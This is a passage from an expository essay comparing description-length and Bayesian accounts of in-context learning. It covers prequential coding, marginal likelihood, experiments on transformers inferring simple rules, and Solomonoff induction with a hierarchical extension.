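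The predictor's regret, the number of extra bits it needs compared with the best coin, grows slowly. For 1,000 tosses with 800 heads, the predictor needs about 727 bits and the best coin 722. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the general rule, which Rissanen and Dawid discovered independently in 1984. For well-behaved models with k adjustable numbers, the regret after n items is roughly (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. With k = 1 and n = 1,000, the first term is about 5 bits.

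A learning curve plots the loss on each item against the number of items already seen, and the area under it is the total code length. A horizontal line at the final level of loss divides this area in two. The part below the line is the code length of the data for someone who already had the fitted model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the part above the line as an estimate of the description length of the final model. If a learner needs few examples, its curve falls quickly and the part above the line is small. Elmoznino and colleagues use this to link simplicity to fast learning.

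*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied prequential coding to neural networks. Alice and Bob both have a set of images, but only Alice has the labels. They agree beforehand on a network, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first batch of labels in a code that treats all classes as equally likely. They each train the network on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. Bob decodes it, they both retrain on everything so far, and the process repeats. Bob ends up with all the labels and the same trained network without Alice sending any weights.

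For the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the equal-probability code takes 199,000 bits and the best prequential code took 4,100. For the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the figures are 166,000 and 45,300. Sending the network's weights would use far more bits than it saves, since a million weights take 32 million bits at standard precision. A variational code, which uses fewer bits by sending the weights at limited precision, took 89,000 bits on CIFAR-10. Networks with very many weights can therefore compress their data well, provided that the code doesn't have to include the weights at full precision.

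The method also distinguishes learning from memorising. Image networks can reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels, but Blier and Ollivier point out that such labels are almost certain to be incompressible. Memorising the earlier labels doesn't help a network predict the next one, so its prequential code is no shorter than the equal-probability code.

Prequential code length is the sum of the losses on each label as it arrives, so early errors count in full. On CIFAR-10, the best network's loss on new labels fell below that of the equal-probability code after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below that code's until 5,000. A learner with a short prequential code must therefore predict well from small datasets as well as large ones, and people want the same from an in-context learner.

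### How much of the code describes the model

Blier and Ollivier interpret the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the same data as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. Every bit in the message encodes a label, so dividing the bits between the data and the model is only an interpretation. It is a natural one, because Bob started without the network and ended with it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same difference to estimate a model's description length and calls the method useful but not rigorous. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) adds the condition that prequential coding must be a good way to compress the data and the model together.

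In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this interpretation. If training were repeated with the same inputs but new labels from the same source each time, some final weights would come up more often than others. The −log₂ of the probability of any given final weights is a description length for them. For a deterministic training procedure, the expected regret is at least the expected value of this description length, so a learner with low expected regret must produce weights with a short description length on average.

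The theorem requires the trained network to give the observed labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew only the inputs, the final weights and how training behaves. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold for networks that fit their training labels closely, and to fail for networks that underfit or that memorise so strongly that the labels can nearly be worked out from the weights. They could not check the condition directly, so they tested whether regret predicts how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, three badly underfitted networks out of 99 had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length.

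This is the best support so far for treating a short prequential code as evidence of a simple model. However, it concerns image classifiers trained by gradient descent, and Yang and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Their description length measures how predictable the outcome of training is, given a source of data, whereas K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the fitted distribution.

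### From one dataset to next-token training

So far the learner has been fixed. Elmoznino and colleagues write it as T, a function that takes a dataset and returns a model, and they ask which T gives the shortest prequential code. For a dataset with items d₁ to d_N, that code has length

L(D; T) = −Σ log₂ p_t(d_t), summed over t from 1 to N, where p_t = T(d₁, …, d_{t−1}).

Their main text treats L(D; T) as an upper bound on K(D). That works when T is a short program such as gradient descent, because the receiver then needs few bits to reconstruct it. In general the description must include the learner, and an appendix to their paper gives the full bound:

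K(D) ≤ L(D; T) + K(T).

Without the extra term K(T), minimising the prequential length of one dataset would reward memorising it. A learner T that already contains D can predict every item with certainty, which makes L(D; T) zero, but K(T) grows because T includes the dataset.

Their solution is to use a meta-dataset. One learner T_φ, with adjustable weights φ, has to compress M datasets from different tasks, and training minimises the sum of the prequential lengths:

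Σ L(Dⁱ; T_φ) ≥ Σ K(Dⁱ | T_φ), summed over datasets i from 1 to M.

This inequality needs no assumption about where the datasets came from, because it takes the learner as given. It also does not constrain K(T_φ), which can be very large for a trained network. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a learner serving many datasets cannot just memorise one of them. Serving many datasets makes memorising harder but does not rule it out, and a short code for the training datasets does not guarantee a short code for a new one. They state that the learner compresses a new dataset well only when it generalises to that dataset.

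*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* centres on the observation that sequence models already optimise a learner in this way with little computation. Doing so by explicit retraining looks impractical, because Blier and Ollivier had to retrain a network repeatedly to encode one dataset, and the optimiser would need to repeat that for thousands of datasets while adjusting the training procedure itself. In a sequence model, the weights φ define the learner, and the activations after t − 1 items encode the fitted model p_t, whose prediction for item t is the network's output. Each new item in the context replaces a round of retraining, and the whole computation is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can improve the learner.

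With one network as both learner and model, the next-token loss on a dataset is

−Σ log₂ F_φ(d_t | d₁, …, d_{t−1}),

where F_φ is the network's prediction. This is the same sum as L(D; T_φ), so the equality is exact. It holds for any architecture and for items that depend on one another, and it holds for each dataset individually, with no averaging over tasks. For regression tasks the sum covers only the outputs, because both sides already have the inputs. The identity explains why next-token training produces fast learners. The loss counts every prediction, including those made after two or three examples, and a network can reduce it only by getting more out of the examples it has seen.

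### Why the inferred model should be simple

Elmoznino and colleagues use the minimum description length principle to argue from a short code to a simple model. They acknowledge that the trained learner T_φ is not identical to the ideal learner, which minimises K(p) − log₂ p(D), but both compress the data. The true source compresses the data best, so a model that achieves strong compression should be close to the source and likely to generalise. They conclude that T_φ implicitly fits simple models with low error, which their argument makes plausible but does not prove.

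A learner can encode labels in very few bits and still infer a complex model. Suppose every training dataset takes its labels from one of two equally common lookup tables, each with a million random binary entries. The best learner stores both tables and uses the first few labels to infer which one applies. By the regret bound in the previous section, it needs at most one bit to encode any number of labels. The table it infers has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. If the first three labels are all 1, a much simpler model, "always 1", fits them perfectly, but this learner gives it no weight because no training dataset followed that rule.

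What does follow from the code length is that the inferred model is simple for someone who already has the learner. The model is T_φ applied to D, and the prequential code describes D to anyone who has T_φ, so

K(p | T_φ) ≤ L(D; T_φ), up to a constant.

In the example, the inferred table is simple in this sense because one bit is enough to pick it from the two tables the learner stores. To conclude that K(p) itself is low, we also need the learner to be simple or the training datasets to come from simple rules. The second condition may well hold for most of the data people care about, but then the simplicity comes from the data. This fits the result of Panwar and colleagues, whose transformers preferred low frequencies only when these were common in training.

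The ideal learner also commits to a single model. Averaging over the possible models can give better predictions, as in the two-coin bag example, and a learner trained to minimise prequential length would do this.

### A control that predicts points it has already seen

In their main experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues tested what difference the next-token objective makes. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, data and loss function. One network predicted the output for a new input, as in ordinary in-context learning. The control predicted the output for an input chosen at random from those already in its context. Nobody trains in-context learners on the control's task in practice, but it is a direct analogue of minimising training error.

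An ordinary transformer could solve the control's problem by finding the matching input in the context and copying its output. To prevent this, both networks had a bottleneck. In each, a four-layer transformer compressed the whole context into a vector of 128 numbers, and a separate small network predicted the output from only this vector and the new input.

The first of the three kinds of task was linear regression, with three-dimensional inputs and output noise with a variance of 0.04. The second was sinusoid regression, where each function was a sum of three sine waves whose frequencies were the same in every task but whose amplitudes varied. The third was based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. Each task had a secret code of eight digits, with six possible values per digit. The inputs were random guesses, and the labels were the number of digits correct in both value and position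 and the number correct in value regardless of position. For the code 05213424 and the guess 02110204, the labels are 3 and 5.

On tasks not seen in training, the network trained on new points had lower error with short contexts in all three cases. The gap was small for linear regression and larger for sinusoids and Mastermind. With long contexts, the two networks did equally well. In a further test on sinusoids, raising the number of input dimensions widened the gap, and the control needed more examples to catch up. Elmoznino and colleagues expected this because a complexity penalty matters most when data are scarce, and harder tasks require more data.

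To see the inferred models, they replaced the prediction network with a fixed polynomial formula, so the bottleneck had to output the polynomial's coefficients. They trained on 20,000 noisy functions, either all linear or all at most cubic, and gave the networks many more coefficients than these functions need. After 15 examples, the control used high-degree terms to fit the noise. The network trained on new points produced functions much closer to the true ones, with smaller coefficients on the unnecessary terms.

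The polynomial test comes closest to measuring the simplicity of an inferred model, but its result, though clear, does not favour the description-length account over the Bayesian one. In every function the networks trained on, the coefficients above the true degree were zero, so a Bayesian predictor whose prior matches the training functions would also set them to zero. The other comparisons do not separate the two accounts either. The experimenters drew their tasks from known distributions, for which the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss on a new point at every context length. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore also beat the control, especially when examples are few and the prior matters most. A better test would train networks on complex functions and check whether they still preferred simple ones.

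### Gradient descent, architecture and sequences

The second comparison is with ordinary gradient descent. For each dataset, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a new five-layer network from random weights on 20 to 2,000 points and stopped when its error on held-out data no longer improved. The in-context learner had lower error on all three kinds of task when there were few points. With more data, gradient descent caught up on the regression tasks and did better on Mastermind. On linear regression they also tried gradient descent with early stopping or a penalty on large weights. These methods shortened gradient descent's prequential code, but the in-context learner was still better with little data.

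The in-context learner does better with little data because it had trained on 10,000 datasets of the same kind, while each gradient-descent network started with no knowledge of the task family. In the full bound, gradient descent has a higher L(D; T) but a much lower K(T), and the learning curves show only L(D; T).

The Mastermind result shows that the trained transformer is far from an ideal learner. There are 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) possible codes, so specifying one takes 21 bits. A Bayesian predictor that knew the rules and treated all codes as equally likely would incur a total loss of at most 21 bits before predicting every label correctly. No other method could beat it by much on a long dataset. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that the in-context learner underfits. They suggest that this is because a single pass through a network allows little computation, and because activations cannot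 represent as complex a model as weights can.

The bottleneck probably contributed too. In the paper's comparison of architectures, a transformer without the bottleneck did well on Mastermind, but the bottlenecked transformer and two versions of Mamba, a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size state as it reads, did not. On sequences from hidden Markov models, the Mamba networks beat the transformer without a bottleneck. All of these networks trained on the same objective, so the objective alone does not determine how short a code the network achieves. The argument also covers only tasks to which the learner generalises. GPT-4, for example, predicted poorly on Mastermind in the same paper.

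The hidden Markov data test the claim that the account also applies when items depend on one another. Each sequence used 50 symbols and 20 hidden states, and the test sequences came from combinations of transition and emission rules that were absent from the networks' training data. To include the control and gradient descent, Elmoznino and colleagues turned each sequence into a regression problem, with the position as input and the symbol as output. At every context length, the network trained to predict the next symbol did well and the other two methods failed. This is weak evidence about simplicity, because the regularities in such data lie in how one symbol follows another, and a method that fits symbols to positions doesn't model those regularities, however simple or complex its models are.

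In another experiment on the same kind of data, Elmoznino and colleagues trained some networks on their predictions at all positions in a sequence, and others only on their predictions in the second half, after reading the first. They conjectured that the second kind of training would encourage compression less, so those networks would generalise worse. Those networks did worse on short contexts, where they had received no training signal, but beyond 100 symbols, half the maximum length, the two groups did not differ significantly. Elmoznino and colleagues take this to suggest that training on the whole sequence did not lead to simpler models here.

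We would expect this pattern on the Bayesian account, because the best prediction at position 150 is the posterior predictive given the first 149 symbols, whether or not the network also trained on position 10. The result is consistent with the identity between loss and code length, since the loss at early positions is part of the code length. It does not support the further idea that training on early positions leads the network to infer simpler models at later positions.

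### The case against needing a prior

In an appendix, Elmoznino and colleagues list four advantages they see over the Bayesian account. The first is that the meta-dataset need not come from any well-defined distribution over tasks, because code length is a property of individual datasets and can be added up over any finite collection. This has precedent in work on description length. Blier and Ollivier do not assume that their labels come from a true distribution, and Rissanen regarded learning as finding useful properties of data, whether or not the data have a true source.

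They also argue that minimising the summed code length need not give the network a prior over models. It may do so if a prior is the best way for that network to compress the meta-dataset, so they describe their theory as a generalisation of the Bayesian one. Similarly, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* treats a Bayesian mixture as just one of several codes that do nearly as well as the best model in hindsight. Statisticians often work with sets of models that they know to be wrong. A prior over such a set would express certainty that one of the models is right if its weights were degrees of belief, but the weights can be used to make codes short without implying any belief. This supports a different interpretation of the prior, but a Bayesian mixture code still uses the same weights.

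Their third objection is methodological. In a trained network, the prior over models depends on the meta-dataset, an initial prior from before training, and an implicit inference process. Nobody specifies the last two, and both are hard to study. A Bayesian can always attribute a network's success or failure on a task unlike any in its training to the structure of the initial prior. Elmoznino and colleagues call such explanations just-so stories. They prefer explanations based on features that researchers control, such as the architecture and the training objective. For example, if the tasks are built from reusable parts and the architecture favours combining parts, success on new combinations is easy to understand. That explanation is more concrete, but "the right inductive bias", like "the right prior", can be made to fit any result unless someone specifies it in advance.

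Networks do not always predict as a Bayesian learner would with the training tasks as its prior. Elmoznino and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers trained on sufficiently many different tasks behaved as if their prior were much broader, which let them adapt to tasks outside the training set. The description-length account allows for this because it does not require the learner to reach the Bayesian optimum. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that the network may have lacked the capacity to encode a complicated prior over many specific tasks, and so have learned a simpler approximation that covered more of them. They do not test this explanation.

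## How far the two accounts are mathematically the same

The description-length account uses prequential code length to evaluate a learner. Bayesian statisticians evaluate a prior and its tasks by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to the whole dataset. For a learner that predicts by Bayes' rule, the two measures are equivalent, because the code length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Much of what Elmoznino and colleagues argue about code length therefore has an exact Bayesian counterpart, including the penalty on complex models. The match is incomplete because some learners have a prequential code length but don't correspond to a prior over any natural set of tasks.

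### Marginal likelihood as a code length

By the chain rule of probability, the mixture's probability for a dataset D with items d₁ to d_N is the product of its predictions for each item in turn:

M(D) = M(d₁) × M(d₂ | d₁) × … × M(d_N | d₁, …, d_{N−1}).

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ M(D) = −Σ log₂ M(d_t | d₁, …, d_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to N.

The left side is minus the log of the marginal likelihood. Each term on the right is the log loss of the posterior predictive on one item, so the sum is the prequential code length of a learner that updates by Bayes' rule. The identity holds for each individual dataset D, whether or not D came from one of the tasks in the mixture.

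*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses this identity to show that models that learn quickly have a high marginal likelihood. This result is the Bayesian counterpart of the link Elmoznino and colleagues draw between short codes and fast learning.

The Bayesian bound on regret also has a direct interpretation as a code. For every task θ with prior weight w(θ),

−log₂ M(D) ≤ −log₂ P(D|θ) + log₂ 1/w(θ).

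The right side is the length of a two-part code that uses log₂ 1/w(θ) bits to specify θ and then encodes D with θ's probabilities. The inequality holds for every θ, including the one that makes the two-part code shortest. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* concludes that the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same weights.

The nine coins from the previous section, with probabilities of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, show the difference. For the tosses heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, the two-part code uses 3.2 bits to name the best coin and 3.6 for the tosses, 6.8 in total. A mixture that gives each coin a weight of 1/9 uses 4.8 bits, because several other coins also give the tosses a fairly high probability, which adds to the mixture's total probability. On a long record, one coin usually ends up with nearly all the posterior weight,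 and the two code lengths are then nearly equal.

### How averaging penalises flexible models

Suppose that a coin's bias is unknown and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging over the bias gives any particular sequence of n tosses with h heads the probability

M = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

For 8 tosses with 7 heads this is 1/72, or 6.17 bits. The prediction rule from earlier, (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), gives the same number. If the tail comes last, the rule assigns the observed outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7, 7/8 and 1/9, and their product is 1/72. If the tail comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 3/5, 4/6, 5/7, 6/8 and 7/9, and the product is again 1/72. The order changes the loss on individual tosses but not the total.

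A model that assumes a fair coin needs 8 bits for any sequence of 8 tosses, so the unknown-bias model has the shorter code for a sequence with 7 heads. For a sequence with 4 heads, the unknown-bias model assigns a probability of 1/630, which corresponds to 9.30 bits, so the fair-coin model has the shorter code.

| Heads in 8 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Best coin in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
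| 8 | 8 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 bits |
| 7 | 8 bits | 6.17 bits | 4.35 bits |
| 6 | 8 bits | 7.98 bits | 6.49 bits |
| 5 | 8 bits | 8.98 bits | 7.64 bits |
| 4 | 8 bits | 9.30 bits | 8 bits |

The unknown-bias model contains the fair coin as a special case, so its best coin always fits at least as well. It still loses on balanced sequences because its probabilities for the 256 possible sequences must add up to 1, and it reserves more of that total for lopsided sequences than the fair coin does. It gives each possible number of heads, from 0 to 8, a total probability of 1/9. The 70 sequences with 4 heads therefore share about 11%, while the fair coin gives them 27%. The fair coin has the shorter code for 182 of the 256 sequences. The flexible model is penalized on these sequences even though the calculation includes no explicit measure of complexity.

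For models with more adjustable numbers, Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give an approximation that makes the penalty visible:

−log₂ M(D) ≈ −log₂ P(D|θ̂) + (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + ½ log₂ |I(θ̂)| − log₂ w(θ̂).

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting values of the model's k adjustable numbers, w(θ̂) is the prior density at those values, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities change when those numbers change. Together, the last three terms approximate the regret relative to the best fit. For 7 heads in 8 tosses, they add up to 1.77 bits, while the exact regret is 1.82 bits.

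The penalty depends partly on the prior density at θ̂. If the prior is concentrated around θ̂, the density there is high and the penalty shrinks, however many parameters the model has. The penalty therefore reflects how thinly the prior spreads its weight over the model's possibilities, which differs from the length of the shortest program for the fitted rule. In an extreme case, the learner with two stored lookup tables infers a very complex rule with a regret of at most 1 bit. A Bayesian predictor therefore favors rules with low Kolmogorov complexity only if its prior gives them more weight.

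Grünwald and Roos add that the argument does not need a prior. Any method that represents a flexible model by a single distribution over datasets is subject to the same constraint, because the probabilities must add up to 1 however the method assigns them. The penalty therefore arises in description-length methods as well as in Bayesian statistics.

A predictor can also average over the two coin models. With equal weights, the combined code takes 6.81 bits for a sequence with 7 heads and 8.51 bits for one with 4. By the regret bound, it is never more than 1 bit longer than the better model's code. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes this as the advantage of model averaging, since the code length stays close to the best model's without anyone having to choose a model. A network trained on a mixture of simple and flexible tasks should behave the same way if it approximates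 the posterior predictive.

### Transformers trained on simple and complex tasks

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this with Markov chains in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. In an order-1 chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from randomly drawn chains, half of each order, and then gave it 300-symbol sequences from new chains. After enough training, its predictions for order-1 sequences matched how often each symbol had followed the current symbol in the prompt. For order-3 sequences, its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols. A second network, trained on orders 1 and 2, also used the right order for each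 prompt.

They explain the result with the marginal likelihood. With V symbols, a chain of order s has V^s possible histories and V − 1 free numbers for each, so for a long sequence of n symbols

log p(sequence | s) ≈ log-likelihood of the best fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) log n.

With three symbols, for example, an order-1 chain has 6 free numbers and an order-3 chain has 54. If the sequence has order 1, both fit it almost equally well, so the penalty favours order 1. If it has order 3, the order-3 chain's advantage in fit grows in proportion to n while the penalty grows only with log n, so the advantage eventually exceeds the penalty. The formula overstates the penalty for short sequences, in which many histories have occurred only a few times.

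Their regression experiment is easier to analyse exactly. Each task had 20 inputs and no noise, and in half of the tasks only the first 10 inputs affected the output. Given 15 examples from one of these simpler tasks, least squares can fit the data perfectly with all 20 coefficients or with only the first 10, but the two solutions usually give different predictions for a new input. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the 10-coefficient solution.

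An exact Bayesian predictor would do the same with complete confidence. Ten examples determine the 10 coefficients of a simple task, and those coefficients give an exact prediction for the eleventh output. If the output depended on all 20 inputs, the eleventh output could still take any value, and the probability that it would match that prediction exactly is zero. Once the eleventh output matches, the predictor is therefore certain that the task is simple, although both kinds of task still fit every example in the prompt.

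These results fit either account as long as the training data contain simple tasks. Deora and colleagues also trained networks only on the complex tasks. A network trained only on order-3 chains still used three-symbol histories when the prompt came from an order-1 chain. In the regression version, the network used all the coefficients even when half of them were zero. These networks minimised next-token loss, and therefore prequential code length, as the others did, but they showed no preference for the simpler rule. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is the distribution of random order-3 chains would show no preference either, because that distribution gives zero probability to chains that are exactly order 1. In these experiments, the preference for simple rules came from the training tasks, and the next-token objective alone did not produce it.

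Other variations show where the networks depart from the Bayesian ideal. When Deora and colleagues raised the share of order-1 sequences in training, the network had increasing difficulty learning order-3 statistics and tended to treat every sequence as order 1. Such a change would barely affect an exact Bayesian predictor. Even with nine order-1 sequences for every order-3 one, the prior favours order 1 by only 3.2 bits, which the evidence from a few hundred symbols can easily outweigh. Larger training batches reduced the problem, so it probably comes from optimisation. LSTMs needed far more capacity than transformers to pick the right order, though both were trained on the same objective.

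Prompts from order-2 chains are a harder case for the network trained on orders 1 and 3. A learner that looked for the shortest adequate description would predict each symbol from the previous two. A Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only orders 1 and 3 would eventually treat the sequence as order 3. The network's predictions were almost equally close to those of both, so this test doesn't favour either account.

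Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of 5 to 7 bits. One rule copied the first bit, and the other took a majority vote of three other bits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 followed the copying rule on a query where the two rules gave different answers. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed with that rule more often. This shows that a large language model preferred one simple rule over one complex rule, but not why. Copying a bit may be more common than majority votes in GPT-4's training data.

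### A network as an approximate mixture code

Blier and Ollivier's variational code, which approximates a Bayesian mixture code, was about twice as long as their prequential code on CIFAR-10. The gap is due more to the variational approximation than to Bayesian codes in general, so it need not conflict with the chain-rule identity. Prior-data fitted networks now provide a better approximation.

TabPFN is a network of this type for tables of data. As the overview *TabPFN* (2025) explains, its developers draw the synthetic training tables from a prior over structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of some of the others. The functions are neural networks or decision trees, so the prior covers non-linear and discontinuous relationships.

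*Rethinking Description Length* uses TabPFN's in-context predictions to encode the labels of real datasets. By the chain rule this is a prequential code, and to the extent that TabPFN approximates its posterior predictive, it is also a mixture code. On datasets from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection of classification problems, this code was consistently shorter than the prequential code from ordinary neural networks trained by gradient descent. On real data, a good approximation to a mixture code can therefore be shorter than Blier and Ollivier's kind of code.

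This comparison has the same limitation as the previous section's comparison of in-context learning with gradient descent, because the code length does not include TabPFN itself, which was already trained on a vast number of synthetic tables. The result shows that TabPFN's prior suits these datasets, and a code built on a badly chosen prior would have been longer.

### The universal prior

So far the prior has covered a limited set of tasks. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that an ideal predictor should consider every computable generator and give more weight to those with short programs. With the prior

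w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) over all generators ν, Bayesian prediction is Solomonoff induction. No program can carry it out, because K is uncomputable. Write ξ for the resulting mixture. Z is at most 1, so log₂ 1/w(ν) is at most K(ν), and the regret bound becomes

−log₂ ξ(D) ≤ K(ν) − log₂ ν(D), for every computable generator ν.

The right side is the expression that Elmoznino and colleagues' ideal learner minimises by choosing a single model. Solomonoff induction averages over all the models, giving more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and its code is at least as short as the code from a single model. The two accounts come closest here because a generator's prior weight and its description length are the same quantity on different scales.

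*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a related result for functions that predict labels from inputs. The algorithmic probability of such a function f is the probability that a universal machine running a random program computes f. The negative logarithm of this probability equals K(f), up to an additive constant. Infinitely many programs may compute f, but their combined probability is at most a constant times that of the shortest one.

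The bound on regret does not grow with the length of the data, so the average regret per item falls to zero for any computable source. The bound also holds for every ν, not only the true source. Suppose the data are 20 tosses of the coin whose bias takes 1,000 bits to describe. Taking ν to be the true source gives a useless bound, but taking ν to be a fair coin, which has a short program, bounds the total loss at a little over 20 bits. On short datasets Solomonoff induction therefore does at least as well as a simple approximation to the source. The arbitrary digits of the bias can improve its predictions only when there is enough data to reveal them.

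These guarantees apply to an exact Bayesian predictor, while a trained network is at best close to one. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how far the guarantees still hold for an approximate predictor. If a network's expected loss on its training distribution is η bits per sequence above the minimum, it needs exactly η more bits than the mixture, averaged over tasks according to the prior. But if nearly all of this excess falls on one task with prior weight w, the network needs about η/w extra bits on that task.

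With η = 0.01 and a task of weight one in a thousand, this comes to about 10 bits, on top of the exact predictor's bound of 10. For a task of weight one in a million, the exact predictor's regret is at most 20 bits, but the network's excess could be 10,000 bits. Li and Teng prove that such cases exist by constructing a predictor that matches the mixture except after an unlikely opening, where it guesses uniformly for a while. Under a universal prior, w is about 2^(−K), so the possible excess grows exponentially with the complexity of the task. A network can therefore be very close to Solomonoff induction in average log loss and still have no useful guarantee on a particular complex task. The GINC experiments showed the same gap between average loss and performance on rare cases.

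Li and Teng also bound the error for cases between these extremes. If no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is at most of order log C + Cη. This gives a quantitative reason to add training data for rare but important tasks, because doing so lowers C.

### Adding a dataset to Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the continuation of one sequence. A language model trains on many separate documents and then predicts a new one, so Solomonoff induction has no counterpart to training. One could join the documents into a single long sequence, but their order might contain information, for example if someone had sorted them.

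Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, adds a second level. Each universal machine U defines its own Solomonoff prior P_U, where P_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when its input is a series of random bits. Young puts a hyperprior H, a prior over priors, on the universal machines:

P_H(x) = Σ H(U) P_U(x), summed over machines U.

After a dataset X, the weight of each machine U is proportional to H(U) times the product of P_U(x) over all sequences x in X. Machines on which the observed sequences have short programs gain weight. If a typical document has a program 5 bits shorter on one machine than on another, ten documents multiply the first machine's weight relative to the second by about 2^50.

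The regret bound also applies to whole datasets. Young's predictor needs at most log₂ 1/H(U_μ) more bits for the entire dataset than the generator of the sequences does, where U_μ is the machine that computes the generator. This bound does not depend on the number of sequences, so the average excess per sequence goes to zero as that number grows.

Young proves that the predictors of this form are exactly the Solomonoff predictors, so the extra level adds no new predictors. One direction of the proof is easy, since a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture, and multiplying the weights at the two levels gives the weight of each generator.

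The other direction starts with any Solomonoff predictor ξ and shows that it can be written as a mixture over all Solomonoff predictors. One such mixture, c, is among the generators that ξ already includes, so ξ gives it some positive weight, say 0.02. If half of that weight, 0.01, is set aside, the rest of ξ, rescaled to make up for the missing part, still gives positive weight to every generator, so it is another Solomonoff predictor ξ′. Then ξ = 0.99 ξ′ + 0.01 c. Since c is a mixture over all Solomonoff predictors and ξ′ is one of those predictors, ξ is also a mixture over all of them. The argument proves that the mixture exists but gives no general way to find it.

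A hierarchical predictor that has learned from a dataset is therefore still a Solomonoff predictor, but with a different universal machine. In this idealized setting, training amounts to changing the machine on which programs must be short. A Bayesian would call this a new prior over sequences. Elmoznino and colleagues would say that complexity is now measured relative to a different learner, since their bound for a trained network concerns K(D | T_φ).

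Young proposes the construction as an upper limit on what learning from a set of sequences can achieve. It is as uncomputable as the original, and the theorem does not show that trained transformers approximate it. Young motivates the two-level form by deriving it from a theorem about unordered data, but has to assume that the mixture this second theorem provides is computable in the relevant sense. Mathematicians have proved this for sequences of real numbers but not for this case.

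### Exchangeable data and the implied prior

Young relies on Bruno de Finetti's 1931 theorem. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items, as with the eight tosses that have probability 1/72 wherever the tail comes. If a predictor's probabilities for an infinite sequence are exchangeable, then by this theorem they are those of a mixture of tasks whose weights are a prior. Each task generates items independently from one fixed distribution.

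This limits how far a learner can avoid using a prior. Someone might predict heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2) only because this rule gives short codes, without any belief about coins. The rule is exchangeable, so its predictions are still exactly those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the bias. Grünwald and Roos point out that the rule (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1) corresponds to Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to biases near 0 and 1.

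*A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN* (2026) also takes the prediction rule as the basic object, because TabPFN never explicitly represents a posterior, and derives statements about uncertainty from that rule. If the rule is exactly exchangeable, the prior exists even if nothing in the network represents it.

The theorem requires sequences that could continue forever. If you draw two balls without replacement from a bag with one red and one blue ball, red-blue and blue-red each have probability 1/2, so the order makes no difference. But no mixture of independent draws gives these probabilities, because any mixture that allows both colours also allows two balls of the same colour. A network with a limited context could in principle be exchangeable in the same way, without being equivalent to a mixture of independent draws.

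Many learners are not exchangeable, and gradient descent is the most important example. Suppose a coder predicts coin tosses with one adjustable number p, its probability of heads. It starts at 1/2, and after each toss it moves a quarter of the way towards the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. This is gradient descent on squared error with a fixed step size. For tails, heads, heads, it gives the observed results probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.531, for a total of 3.33 bits. For heads, heads, tails, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.281, for a total of 3.51 bits. Every mixture of coins gives these two sequences the same probability, so no prior over coins can reproduce this coder's predictions.

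The difference also matters for curriculum design. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the order of the data can have a large effect on prequential code length, and suggest using this to design better curricula. Reordering the data can reduce the total code length for Blier and Ollivier's coder, which retrains a network on growing batches of labels, but not for a Bayesian mixture of independent tasks, whose total code length is the same in every order.

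A second difference arises for coders that fit one model at a time. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* contrasts predictors that always use a member of the model with the Bayesian predictive distribution, which mixes several members and usually lies outside the model. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. After four observations, a coder that plugs in their average predicts with a variance of 1. A Bayesian with a flat prior uses a variance of 1.25 to allow for uncertainty about the mean. Grünwald and Roos report that plug-in codes and Bayesian mixtures can agree exactly only for coins and their many-sided equivalents. In other models the two can usually be made similar but not identical, and the plug-in codes tend to be worse at choosing between models.

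### When "Bayesian" is a testable description

A predictor can depend on the order of the items it sees and still be Bayesian, as the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues illustrate. De Finetti's theorem covers only mixtures of tasks whose items are independent. One could therefore look for a different set of tasks under which the gradient-descent coder is Bayesian.

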